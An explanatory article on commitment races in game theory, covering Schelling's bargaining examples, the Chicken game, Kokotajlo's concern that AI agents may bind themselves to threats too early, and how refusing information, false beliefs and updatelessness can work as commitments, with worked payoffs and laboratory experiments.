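# Ignorance, False Belief and Updatelessness in Commitment Races

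## What a commitment race is

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by binding itself to a demand or threat before it learns what the others have bound themselves to, although all of them would do better if all waited. The idea comes from the study of bargaining in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI safety researchers took it up because software agents may become able to bind themselves faster and more firmly than humans can. Here, "commitment" means specifically a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later choices and that others can learn of.

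Chicken is the standard example. Two drivers head towards each other on a road with room for one. Each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. Each driver's best outcome is to dare while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is a collision. If one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in view of the other, the other has to either swerve or crash. The driver who gave up control therefore gets their best outcome, unless the other driver has thrown out a wheel too.

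### How binding oneself can pay

The economist Thomas Schelling gave this move its classic treatment. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) illustrates it with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller would accept less, and each knows this about the other. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. But at any such price, at least one of them would have conceded more if pressed, and the other knows it, so argument alone does not settle the price.

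Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him a total of $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller can confirm this by reading the bet, and must either sell for $16,000 or not sell. The bet helps the buyer because it makes paying a higher price worse for him.

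This works only if the seller knows about the bet and the bet stays in force. If the seller doesn't know, the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party, who collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, a small sum to release the buyer. If the third party accepts, the buyer and seller are in the same position as before the bet.

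Both conditions bear on credibility, which is the other side's reason to believe that an agent will do what it has announced even when doing so hurts it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes an army with a bridge behind it. The enemy expects the army to retreat if pressed, and therefore presses. Once the army has burned the bridge, its preference for retreat no longer matters, and the enemy has to decide whether to attack troops who can only fight. An agent's character can also make a threat credible. Schelling cites a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks around London with one hand on the trigger of a bomb in his pocket. The police leave him alone because they believe he would press it. A responsible government is harder to believe because its adversaries expect it to reconsider when the moment comes, so it has to get rid of the options they expect it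 to take.

The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* sort such devices into three kinds: cutting one's freedom of action, as with the bridge; changing one's future payoffs, as with the bet; and manipulating risk. Contrary to a common belief, they also argue that a credible threat need not hurt the target more than the party making it, as Schelling (1960) had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A target that believes the threat compares only its own outcomes. In Chicken, for example, removing the steering wheel works even though a crash is equally bad for both drivers.

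Schelling's essay imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has won, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Whoever makes the first firm offer leaves the other to take it or lose the sale. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling treats the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. He compares the result with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the party who could still have prevented an accident is responsible for it. A successful commitment similarly leaves the other side with the last chance to prevent a bad outcome.

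Schelling then has the two parties bargain by post. Each party is bound by an offer on signing it, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible positions and no sale takes place. Each therefore has to guess, before signing, whether the other has already signed. This example contains most of what later writers say about commitment races.

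### Chicken in numbers

Fixed payoffs make the trade-off exact. In the table each cell gives driver A's payoff and then driver B's.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **A dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

The values 0, −1 and −10 come from a similar game in Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness*. The −0.5 for a double swerve is a convenient value halfway between the payoffs for winning the road (0) and giving it up (−1).

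In the first case, neither driver can commit, and A thinks that B will dare with probability p. If A dares, A crashes with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so A's average payoff is −10p. If A swerves, A gets −1 with probability p and −0.5 otherwise, for an average of −0.5 − 0.5p. Daring is better when 10p is less than 0.5 + 0.5p. This requires p to be less than 1/19, a little over 5 per cent, so A needs to be quite sure that B will swerve.

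The game has three equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither driver gains by changing strategy alone. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each driver dares at random with probability 1/19, which makes the other indifferent between daring and swerving. The chance of a crash is then 1/19 times 1/19, or 1/361, which is under 0.3 per cent. Each driver averages −10/19, about −0.53, slightly worse than the −0.5 each would get if both swerved. This mild result depends on each driver being right about the other. If each wrongly puts the other's chance of daring below 1/19, both dare and the crash is certain.

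If B can see that A has no steering wheel, B no longer has to guess what A will do. B compares −1 for swerving with −10 for crashing and swerves, and A gets 0. Compared with both drivers swerving, A's commitment moves half a point from B to A and leaves their combined loss at 1. A fine for swerving could replace the thrown wheel, but it would have to exceed 9 points, because A avoids losing 9 points by swerving if B drives straight. Schelling makes the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a commitment backed by too small a penalty fails to convince, and that a player who understands this does not make it.

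The danger comes from commitments that the drivers cannot see in time. Suppose that both would swerve if neither committed, and that A must decide whether to throw out the wheel without knowing what B has done. If B has not committed, A gains 0.5 by committing. If B has already committed, A loses 9 by committing, the difference between −1 and −10. A therefore breaks even when the probability that B has already committed is 1/19, as before. Deciding whether to commit blind is itself a game of Chicken, played one stage earlier.

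### Agents that threaten and give in

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) applied this reasoning to advanced AI in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He offered it as a set of strong claims, vaguely stated and weakly held, though a year later he added that he thought the problem was one of the most important things to think about. The post is about "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their situation came about. Such an agent does not care whether it faces a bad choice only because somebody set out to threaten it.

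Kokotajlo calls such agents both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten whenever they expect the victim to yield without retaliating, and they yield to credible threats because, once the threat is in place, yielding is their best remaining option. B, who sees that A has no steering wheel, is a coward in this sense, and A, who predicted B's response, is a bully. Concern for reputation usually restrains both habits. For example, a child who expects the schoolyard bully to come back tomorrow has a reason not to hand over the lunch money today. Kokotajlo thinks this restraint can fail when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little. He also notes that repeated play does not rule out lopsided results, citing the folk theorem, a family of proofs that repeated games can sustain a very wide range of outcomes.

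Agents like these benefit from committing first, but Kokotajlo uses clock time only as a metaphor for this order. Each agent learns about the others and makes choices along its own subjective timeline, and at any point it gives way to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose A throws out its steering wheel at noon and B, who has seen nothing, does the same at one o'clock. B acts an hour later but does not count as second, so the two will crash. If B instead works out at eleven what A will do at noon, B loses the race then, an hour before A acts.

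Macé and colleagues build their example on the same point. One player is a predictor, an agent that foresees another's policy and chooses its own move in response. The predictor moves first in time, and the other player, Alice, sees its move before making her own. If Alice's policy is to swerve when she sees a dare, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever she sees, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. Although Alice acts second, her policy comes first, because the predictor foresees it before choosing. But to have that policy, she must be an agent who would actually crash if the predictor got her policy wrong and dared.

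So knowledge can harm an agent. A coward that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own is in the position of the driver who sees the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window. But thinking longer is also valuable, since a hasty commitment may be a foolish one. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that weigh the motive to commit before learning of a rival's commitment against the motive to think longer. Kokotajlo claims that the first motive makes agents commit much earlier than would otherwise be best. He likens the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both do well if both keep passing, but each would rather take the larger share just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each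 benefits from committing early.

Kokotajlo argues that agents may bind themselves before they are clever enough, at least in the relevant ways, to foresee the bad outcome and choose better commitments. For example, two AIs that each resolved to punish bullying, but with slightly different ideas of a fair demand, could end up at war years later.

People have some protection from commitment races because they are bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been physically able to carry out the threat. An AI might only need to alter its own code to bind itself. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), which studies how to prevent failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, considers AIs that make credible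 commitments by deploying subagents with auditable instructions. The group sees potential benefits, since an AI could promise to cooperate on condition that its counterpart has made the same promise, which people can rarely do in a way that others can check. It also sees danger, since the same abilities would let several parties lock in incompatible demands. Whether capable AI agents would come under pressure to commit early is disputed.

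### Three ways of not giving way

A coward gives way because it learns of the other side's commitment, believes what it learned, and then does what looks best given that belief. An agent can break this sequence at any step.

An agent that refuses information chooses not to learn something, such as whether the other driver still has a steering wheel, but does not distort the beliefs it already has. An agent with a distorted belief holds that belief for its effect on the agent's behaviour, even though the evidence does not support it. For instance, it might believe that the chance of the other driver daring is below 1/19 when everything it has seen points the other way. An updateless agent may look and believe what it sees, but it follows the policy that looked best from a fixed prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigned before it took in the information.

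An updateful agent, unlike an updateless one, chooses at each moment what looks best given everything it has learned so far. Kokotajlo's cowards are updateful. Updatelessness has attractions outside bargaining, as in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about honouring a bet after seeing that it is lost. Its attraction is plainer in a commitment race, where, as Macé and colleagues observe, agents known to be updateless have a strategic advantage over updateful ones. They worry that early AI systems might hastily adopt a crude version of the policy. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Real agents have not worked out all the consequences of what they know, so they still have to decide how long to think before fixing the policy. Some years before writing the post, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and he reports being glad that he had no way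 to make the resolution binding.

All three kinds of agent can hold out against a commitment that would make a coward yield, and two such agents with incompatible demands can crash. They differ in how much reason they have to hurry. An agent that relies on ignorance or a false belief has to act before it learns the facts, while an agent that would follow the same policy either way might be able to learn them first. The dispute is over which of these approaches contribute to the race and whether any could end it.

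## How refusing information can help a bargainer

In a game of chicken, a driver who sees the other car's steering wheel fly out of the window has to swerve. The driver could do better by looking away, provided that the other driver knows about it in time. Looking away adds no options and leaves the driver knowing less, so it would be a mistake if no other agent were involved.

### Why a lone agent should look

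Suppose driver B meets an empty runaway car that is equally likely to keep going straight or turn off the road. The payoffs are those of the Chicken table, with turning off the road counted as swerving. If B chooses without looking, daring averages −5 and swerving averages −0.75. If B looks first, B swerves only when the car goes straight and averages −0.5, a gain of 0.25 over always swerving.

Looking would not lower B's average at any other probability either. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's reason: "the person is free to ignore the observation". After looking, B can still do anything it could have done without looking. Good's principle, which I. J. Good formalised in 1967, accordingly tells an agent to take free information before making a final choice. It assumes that the agent will maximise expected utility when it chooses, keep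 the same preferences, and update its probabilities in the standard Bayesian way. Under these assumptions, the agent gains on average from looking, unless one action is best whatever it sees.

David Blackwell proved a related result: adding noise to an observation never raises the expected utility of an agent that plays only against nature, meaning circumstances that do not respond to the agent. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) starts from this result.

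Wheeler argues that Good's principle has exceptions even for a lone agent, if the agent assigns an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. These exceptions don't arise for an agent that assigns each event a single probability, as long as its own choices do not affect the facts it is uncertain about. The runaway car meets this condition because its path does not depend on whether B looks, but a car with a driver may not, since the driver might steer differently if B looks.

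### Why the argument fails in games

Suppose the other driver, A, chooses first. If A knows that B will look, A dares, B sees this and swerves, and B gets −1. If A knows that B cannot look, A can't rely on B to react, and the two are playing the ordinary simultaneous game. In that game's mixed equilibrium, B averages −10/19, or about −0.53, which is almost half a point better than when B can see A's move.

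B can still ignore what A did, but doing so no longer helps B. Once A has dared, ignoring A's car means crashing into it, and A knows that B won't do that. Bertschinger and colleagues write that the player who moves second "cannot credibly ignore" the information.

Their example is a market with two competing manufacturers deciding how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total number of units, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 6 units and the follower's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The follower gets true information for free, but earns 7 less than when the firms choose at the same time.

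Information can also hurt everybody. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, retell a card game devised by Bruno Bassan and colleagues. Somebody draws a card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they make the same guess, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, player 2 does best to say the opposite of player 1, and each can expect $3. When both have seen the card, both name its colour and each gets only $2.

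Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, use a series of such examples to show that information can benefit all the players, only the player who receives it, only the player who does not, or nobody. It can do harm even in coordination games, where one would expect public information to help the players settle on the same thing. They find one class of games in which a player never has a reason to reject information. These are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, provided that the players share the same beliefs. A slight departure from either condition is enough to give a player a reason to reject information.

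Chicken is not zero-sum, since both drivers lose in a crash. It also falls outside another safe class, described in *Positive value of information in games*, in which a single outcome is best for everyone, so nobody has a reason to hold out for a different one. The paper also proves a partial converse. For any set of feasible payoffs in which the players disagree about which efficient outcome is best, some game with those payoffs gives a player a reason to prefer less information. Bargainers disagree in this way, since they all want a deal but each wants a different one.

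When a game's outcome depends on who knows what, an outsider with relevant information can affect it by choosing what to tell the players. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, call this outsider a "maven". They define the set of outcomes that the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by passing on information, and use this set to calculate what the information is worth.

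Suppose that in a game of Chicken, driver A moves first and driver B can learn of the move only through a messenger. If both drivers know that the messenger will deliver the news, A dares and gets 0, while B gets −1. If both know that the messenger will keep quiet, each averages −10/19 in the mixed equilibrium. A therefore gains 10/19 of a point from delivery, and B gains 9/19 from silence.

B might also refuse to hear the messenger. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, study agents who can publicly decline to view the signals meant for them. They find that a designer who overlooks this may get a substantially different result than intended, even if the designer only wants to help the agents.

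### Why the ignorance has to be visible

In all these examples, the harm comes from the other player's response. The leading manufacturer produces more because it knows that the follower will see its output. If the leader didn't suspect that the follower could see its output, it would still make 4 units, and the follower would lose nothing by looking.

In the card game, seeing the card helps player 1 only if player 2 doesn't know about it. If neither player has seen the card, player 1 gets $3 on average. Suppose that only player 1 has seen it. If player 2 knows this, player 2 copies player 1's guess and each gets $2. If player 2 wrongly thinks that player 1 is guessing blind, player 2 says the opposite and player 1 gets $6.

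Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, generalizes this point. The usual examples compare the equilibria of two games, one in which a player has some information and one in which the player lacks it. The other players know which game they are in, so their knowledge also differs between the two. Neyman instead places both situations inside one larger game, where only one player's information improves and everyone else's stays the same. The player with better information then cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

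Refusing information therefore helps a bargainer only if others know about the refusal. Schelling had already noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* that ignorance can be an advantage to a player if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account. A secret refusal has the disadvantages of ignorance without this advantage. The refusal also has to last. If B promises not to look and then looks once A has moved, B gets the benefits of appearing ignorant and of being informed, so an opponent who foresees this will disregard the promise. Refusing to look resembles the house buyer's bet in both respects. It is also a commitment, but it restricts what B's later choice can depend on rather than which option B can choose.

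### An experiment on refusing to look

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), Poulsen and Roos tested whether people understand this. They recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen for a bargaining game over 100 points. Player A demands a number of points, and then player B does. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Each subject kept the same role for 15 periods and played with a randomly chosen partner in each. After every period, both partners learned the two demands, what each had earned, and whether B had looked at A's demand before choosing. A hundred points were worth 20 Danish kroner, about $3.60 at the time.

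The subjects played under one of four sets of rules. In the baseline, B always saw A's demand before making their own. Under the other three, B could choose not to see it, and the choice was final. In the "commitment" version, B chose first, and A learned of the choice before making a demand. In the "unobserved commitment" version, B also chose first, but A did not learn what B had chosen. In the "no commitment" version, B chose only after A had made a demand.

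If the players care only about money, A can demand 99 points in the baseline, and B will settle for 1 because the alternative is nothing. This no longer works if A knows that B will not see the demand, because B cannot adjust its own demand in response. Poulsen and Roos predict that both will then ask for 50, so B should refuse to look at A's demand.

The prediction reverses when A does not learn whether B looked. A's demand will be the same either way, so B may as well see it and ask for whatever is left. A blind demand can at best match this result, because asking for too much leaves both players with nothing and asking for too little leaves points unclaimed. The same reasoning applies when A has already moved.

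The subjects' choices came to fit these predictions, but in the commitment version this took time. At first, fewer than 40 per cent of B players refused to look. The share rose by about 3.5 percentage points per period and ended above 85 per cent, averaging 70.7 per cent overall. The average was 18.2 per cent when A did not observe B's choice, and 11.2 per cent when B chose after A had moved. Most B players thus saw from the start that they should look when looking was harmless, but many had to learn to avoid information that would hurt them. B players who had earned more when they refused in earlier periods were more likely to refuse again.

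The table gives the average demands and earnings, in points.

| Rules | B's choice | A demanded | B demanded | A earned | B earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | always looks | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| A learns B's choice | refuses | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| A learns B's choice | looks | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| A does not learn B's choice | refuses | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
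| A does not learn B's choice | looks | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| B chooses after A moves | refuses | 59.5 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| B chooses after A moves | looks | 59.5 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 34.6 |

When A knew that B had refused to look, A asked for exactly 50 points, an equal split, in 343 of 382 cases, and B did so in 337. B earned 46.3 points on average after a visible refusal, compared with 31.2 after looking. When A could not see the refusal, A still demanded about 60 points while B asked for about 49, and refusing lowered B's earnings by about 12 points, to 21.4.

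B players chose whether to refuse, so those who refused may have differed from those who did not. Comparing all players in each version avoids this problem. Weighting the two rows of the commitment version by how often B refused gives B an average of about 42 points, compared with 34.6 in the baseline, and A an average of about 46, compared with 48.9. The option not to look therefore raised B's average by roughly 7 points and lowered A's by about 3.

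B gained more than A lost because the players wasted fewer points. Each clash destroys all 100 points, so the maximum possible clash rate can be calculated from the players' combined earnings. After a visible refusal, each pair earned 92.4 points on average, so at most 7.6 per cent of pairs clashed. The maximum is 16.5 per cent in the baseline and almost 55 per cent when A did not observe the refusal.

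Many of the baseline clashes were deliberate. When A demanded 65 points, about 22 per cent of B players asked for more than the remaining 35, which left both with nothing. When A demanded 80, 70 per cent of B players asked for more than the remaining 20. Poulsen and Roos attribute this to a concern for fairness, which also explains why B earned far more in the baseline than the predicted single point, and why A rarely tried for everything.

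Other experiments suggest that whether people recognize harmful information depends on the setting. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, gave a proposer a choice between two take-it-or-leave-it offers. One always paid the proposer more, but chance determined whether it was also better for the responder. Their results confirmed Schelling's conjecture that ignorance can be a strength in bargaining.

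In an auction experiment, *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, bidders who did not know what the prize was worth to their rivals earned more than bidders who did. Yet when they could choose the rules, about half chose the ones that gave them this information. Poulsen and Roos also point to an experiment with competing manufacturers, in which a substantial share of subjects waited to see the other firm's output although they would always have done better to move early. They suggest that the value of refusing information is easier to learn when the game is as simple as splitting 100 points.

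### Half of the points, not all of them

Refusing to look raised B's predicted share from at most one point to 50. It removed A's advantage of going first without giving that advantage to B, so the two bargained as if they had moved at the same time. A binding demand could have raised B's share much further. If B could commit to asking for 99 points and show this to A before A moved, A would have to choose between 1 point and nothing.

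The figure of 50 also depends on the players choosing an equal split. Once B has refused, any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, including 90 for A and 10 for B. Poulsen and Roos assume that the players choose 50 each because that split is "focal", Schelling's term for a solution that stands out enough for people to settle on it without talking. Their subjects chose it almost nine times in ten, which supports the assumption for people dividing money in a laboratory. Bargainers with different ideas of what is fair might not settle on the same split.

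Chicken has no equal split for the drivers to settle on, because if both swerve, each would rather have dared. When B visibly refuses to look, the game has the same three equilibria as before. In the mixed equilibrium B averages −0.53, which is better than the −1 that B gets by looking but well below the 0 that B would get by throwing out the steering wheel first. The drivers also crash with probability 1/361, whereas they never crash if B looks and gives way. In the Copenhagen experiment, by contrast, a visible refusal made clashes rarer.

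A refusal helps B only if A learns of it before choosing. If A has already thrown out the steering wheel, B's refusal to look won't change what A does, and B may drive into a car that can't turn. So an agent that plans to rely on ignorance has a reason to announce it before the other side commits. In Copenhagen only one side had this option, and the danger is greater when both sides commit without looking.

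### Ignorance as reassurance

So far, B has refused to learn what A did. A player can also refuse to learn how much they would gain by treating the other side badly. This gives the other side a reason to trust the player, which can benefit both, but it does not protect the player from pressure.

Wheeler presents an example by the economist Martin Osborne in which player 1 can either play safe, for a sure payoff of 1, or trust player 2. Player 2 can act fairly or try one of two ways of grabbing more. Only one of these ways works, and which one depends on a fact that neither player knows, with even odds. If player 1 trusts and player 2 acts fairly, both get 2. If player 2 tries to grab more instead, player 1 gets 0, while player 2 gets 3 with the right method and 0 with the wrong one.

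If player 2 doesn't know which method works, grabbing would yield only 1.5 on average, so player 2 acts fairly. Player 1 can see this and trusts player 2. If player 2 learns which method works, and player 1 knows that, player 1 expects player 2 to use the method to get 3. Player 1 therefore plays safe and gets 1. Player 2 then gets at most 1.5 and possibly almost nothing, depending on a number that the example leaves open. Both are worse off because player 2 learned something useful, so player 2 would do better to refuse the information where player 1 can see the refusal.

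Wheeler connects the example to the market for used cars. Buyers who suspect that a dealer knows which cars are bad may refuse to buy. Dealers usually respond by offering certificates and warranties, which give buyers more information. In principle, the market would also recover if the dealers knew as little as their customers.

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, studied this kind of refusal in the laboratory. They showed each pair of participants two games, only one of which the pair would play. Each participant chose whether to learn, at no cost, which game it was, and the other participant learned of this choice before play began. In one environment the players' interests agreed in both games, in another they conflicted in both, and in the third they agreed in one game and conflicted in the other. Some comparisons were between the same people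 in different conditions, and others were between different groups.

Participants recognised that giving up the information could lead their partner to play more cooperatively, and they tended to give it up where the theory of rational play predicts they would. Their choices fit the Copenhagen results, although here participants refused information about the game itself, not about the other player's move.

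The "envelope game" applies the same idea to trust between people. A sealed envelope contains the amount that one player would gain by letting the other down. That player chooses whether to open it, and the other player sees the choice. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) uses a one-shot version to explain why people trust others more when they cooperate without first working out what they would give up. Someone who does not look at the payoffs shows that a large temptation will not sway them.

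Suppose the first player gets 2 by cooperating. Letting the partner down pays 1 nine times out of ten and 6 one time in ten, and a sealed envelope shows which amount applies. The partner gains 1 if the first player cooperates, loses 20 if not, and can walk away, which leaves both with 0. A first player who opens the envelope will cooperate unless it shows 6. The partner would then average −1.1 by staying, so the partner walks away. If the envelope stays closed, letting the partner down is worth only 1.5 on average, so the first player cooperates. The partner can rely on this and stays, so the first player gets 2 and the partner gets 1.

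Refusing to look fails if the temptation is too large. If the rare prize were worth more than 11 instead of 6, the first player would do better on average by defecting without looking, so keeping the envelope closed would not reassure the partner. Refusing also fails if the first player can look in secret. With the original prize of 6, a player who peeks unnoticed and defects only when the large prize is there averages 2.4, compared with 2 for not looking. The partner therefore needs a way to tell that the envelope stayed closed.

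## How a false belief can work as a commitment

In a game of Chicken, a driver who is sincerely convinced that the other car will turn off can still swerve, but sees no reason to. If the other driver knows this, the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash, just as if the first had thrown out the steering wheel. The convinced driver needs no binding device, because going straight is the best choice given what that driver believes.

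Suppose that B dares with probability 0.3, but A believes the probability is only 0.01. A expects to lose 0.1 points on average by daring and 0.505 by swerving, so A dares. At the true probability, A loses 3 points on average by daring and would have lost 0.65 by swerving. If B never learns what A believes, the false belief leaves A 2.35 points worse off on average.

If B learns of A's conviction in time, B swerves, just as if A had no steering wheel, and A gets 0. A was wrong about what B would otherwise have done, but is now almost right about what B does, because B is reacting to that conviction.

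The false belief also has to survive contrary evidence. Daring is A's best option only while A thinks the probability that B will dare is below 1/19. If A starts at 0.01 and updates by Bayes' rule, it will reach 1/19 after seeing anything that is 5.5 times as likely when B is about to dare as when B is about to swerve. The sound of B accelerating might be enough. So A must either avoid such evidence, and so rely on ignorance as well as a false belief, or keep the same belief whatever it sees.

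### A model in which being wrong pays

*Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) studies two-player games in which each player has a rule that determines what it believes the opponent is doing, based on what the opponent really does. If the rule is accurate, the belief matches what the opponent does. A "blind" rule produces the same belief whatever the opponent does. Each player then makes the best choice given its belief. Roughly, the players are in equilibrium if neither would get a higher real payoff with a different rule.

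For false beliefs to help their holders in this model, the players must be bound to act on their beliefs, and each must respond to the behaviour that the other's beliefs produce. A player doesn't have to know what the other believes, as long as it can tell what the other will do.

One of their examples, with the numbers scaled down, is the market with two manufacturers from the previous section, where firms choosing at the same time each made 4 units and earned 16. If one firm blindly believes that its rival makes nothing, it makes 6 units, as a monopolist would, and expects to earn 36. The rival has accurate beliefs and cuts its output to 3. The price is then 3, so the deluded firm earns 18, half what it expected but 2 more than it would have earned with accurate beliefs. The rival earns 9.

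These are the profits that the leader and the follower earned when one firm moved first, although here neither firm does. The deluded firm gains only because its rival reacts. If the rival had kept making 4 units, the price would have fallen to 2 and the deluded firm would have earned only 12.

Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium of this type, in which one player is "strategically stubborn" and the other has accurate beliefs and adapts. In Chicken, A believes that B will swerve, no matter what B actually does, so A dares. B foresees this and swerves, which gives A 0 and B −1. B would gain nothing by becoming stubborn too, because A would dare anyway.

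A false belief about the opponent is a more limited tool than a binding device, because it can only make an agent do what would be sensible if the belief were true. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A false belief about the other's choice therefore can't make cooperating the better option. False beliefs also can't change the equilibrium payoffs in zero-sum games, where a player with accurate beliefs can always secure its usual payoff. In Chicken, a false belief can work as a commitment, because daring is the best reply to an opponent the agent believes will swerve.

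In some games, both players gain from false beliefs. Heller and Winter describe two shops at opposite ends of a street that compete for the customers between them. With accurate beliefs, each charges 1 and earns 0.5. If each mistakes the other's price of 2 for 3, both charge 2 and earn 1, at their customers' expense. The same distortion makes each shop match moderate price cuts, so neither gains by undercutting the other. Optimism raises both shops' profits because each responds to a higher price by raising its own. In Chicken and in the manufacturers' market, a player responds to a bolder opponent by backing down, so one side's optimism hurts the other.

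### Overconfident traders and negotiators

Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, had already applied this reasoning to finance. In their model of two traders who speculate on what they know, an overconfident trader may have a higher expected profit than a rational opponent, and higher than the same trader would have if rational. They explain this by comparing overconfidence to a commitment device in a market like that of the two manufacturers. The overconfident trader trades aggressively, just as the deluded firm overproduces, and the opponent trades less.

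Kyle and Wang also consider two investment funds that each choose a manager. For some parameter values, the funds are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best to hire an overconfident manager whatever the other does, although both would do better if both hired rational ones. They conclude that overconfidence can survive in the long run.

Economists disagree about how widely this applies. *Overconfidence and Market Performance* contrasts Kyle and Wang's view with a tradition going back at least to Armen Alchian in 1950, which holds that irrational traders earn less and either learn or lose their place to rational ones. The number of competitors may matter. In *The commitment effect in belief evolution*, Gehrig, Güth and Levínský (2003) also find that beliefs can commit a firm to more aggressive behaviour, but that the effect fades in large markets. A false belief helps its holder only through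 other agents' reactions, and in a large market the other firms have little reason to react to any single firm.

*Absolute Versus Relative Success* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2021) provides some experimental evidence that confidence shifts the division of a prize. The study recruited 298 people in France, most of them students. Pairs earned a joint prize by answering quiz questions, then had to agree on who would take 70 per cent and who would take 30. Before bargaining, each participant received a private hint, correct three times in four, about whether they had outscored their partner. If both claimed the larger share, they had three minutes to argue, after which the prize shrank to nothing over 30 seconds.

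When one partner received a good hint and the other a bad one, the partner with the good hint took home more on average. But higher confidence reduced the share of the original prize that people received overall. The rules forbade participants to reveal their hints, so confidence must have worked through what they claimed, how they argued and how long they held out. The experiment is less informative about false beliefs as a strategy, because participants with a misleading hint had drawn a reasonable conclusion from their evidence and had not chosen to be confident.

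### False belief compared with refusing to look

When it works, a false belief earns B more than a refusal to look. A visible refusal returns B to the simultaneous game, where B averages −0.53 in Chicken and earns 16 in the market. With a visible false belief, B gets 0 in Chicken and 18 in the market, as much as with a binding device. In the Copenhagen experiment, a visible refusal usually led to an equal split, but B could in theory have won 99 points if A had seen that B was convinced A would ask for only 1.

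But a false belief does more damage than ignorance in other decisions. A driver who declines to look at B's car still has accurate beliefs about drivers in general, whereas one who believes that other drivers dare only 1 per cent of the time will use that figure in every decision that depends on it. Suppose that an airbag would halve the harm of a crash, from 10 points to 5. For a driver who always dares and meets drivers who dare 30 per cent of the time, the airbag is worth 1.5 points per encounter. The deluded driver thinks it is worth 0.05 and won't give up more than that to have it.

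*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines this problem for agents that play many different games. An agent with one fixed belief can do well in environments where the same commitment helps in every game. The paper also identifies a condition under which no fixed belief can outperform an accurate model. An agent that learns from experience through a mistaken model is more flexible, because it can end up with a different false belief, and so a different commitment, in each game. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) likewise found that the accurate model may be vulnerable only to rivals that draw inferences from data. So the most useful kind of error may be in how an agent learns, and such an error is harder to confine to one opponent than a single wrong number.

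A refusal to look is also easier to undo than a false belief. Once the encounter is over, B can look at what A did and has lost only time. An agent with a false belief may never find out that it is wrong, because its opponents' reactions seem to confirm the belief. If every driver who notices A's conviction swerves, A keeps seeing drivers swerve, as it expected. Heller and Winter suggest that learning can reinforce a bias that benefits the agent who has it.

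The error then shows up only when A meets somebody who has not noticed or cannot turn. Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, analyse players who assess the odds differently, each assuming that the other shares its assessment. In their basic case, each player does the opposite of what the other expected, and the two realise only then that they had different models of the game, which for two drivers would be in the crash.

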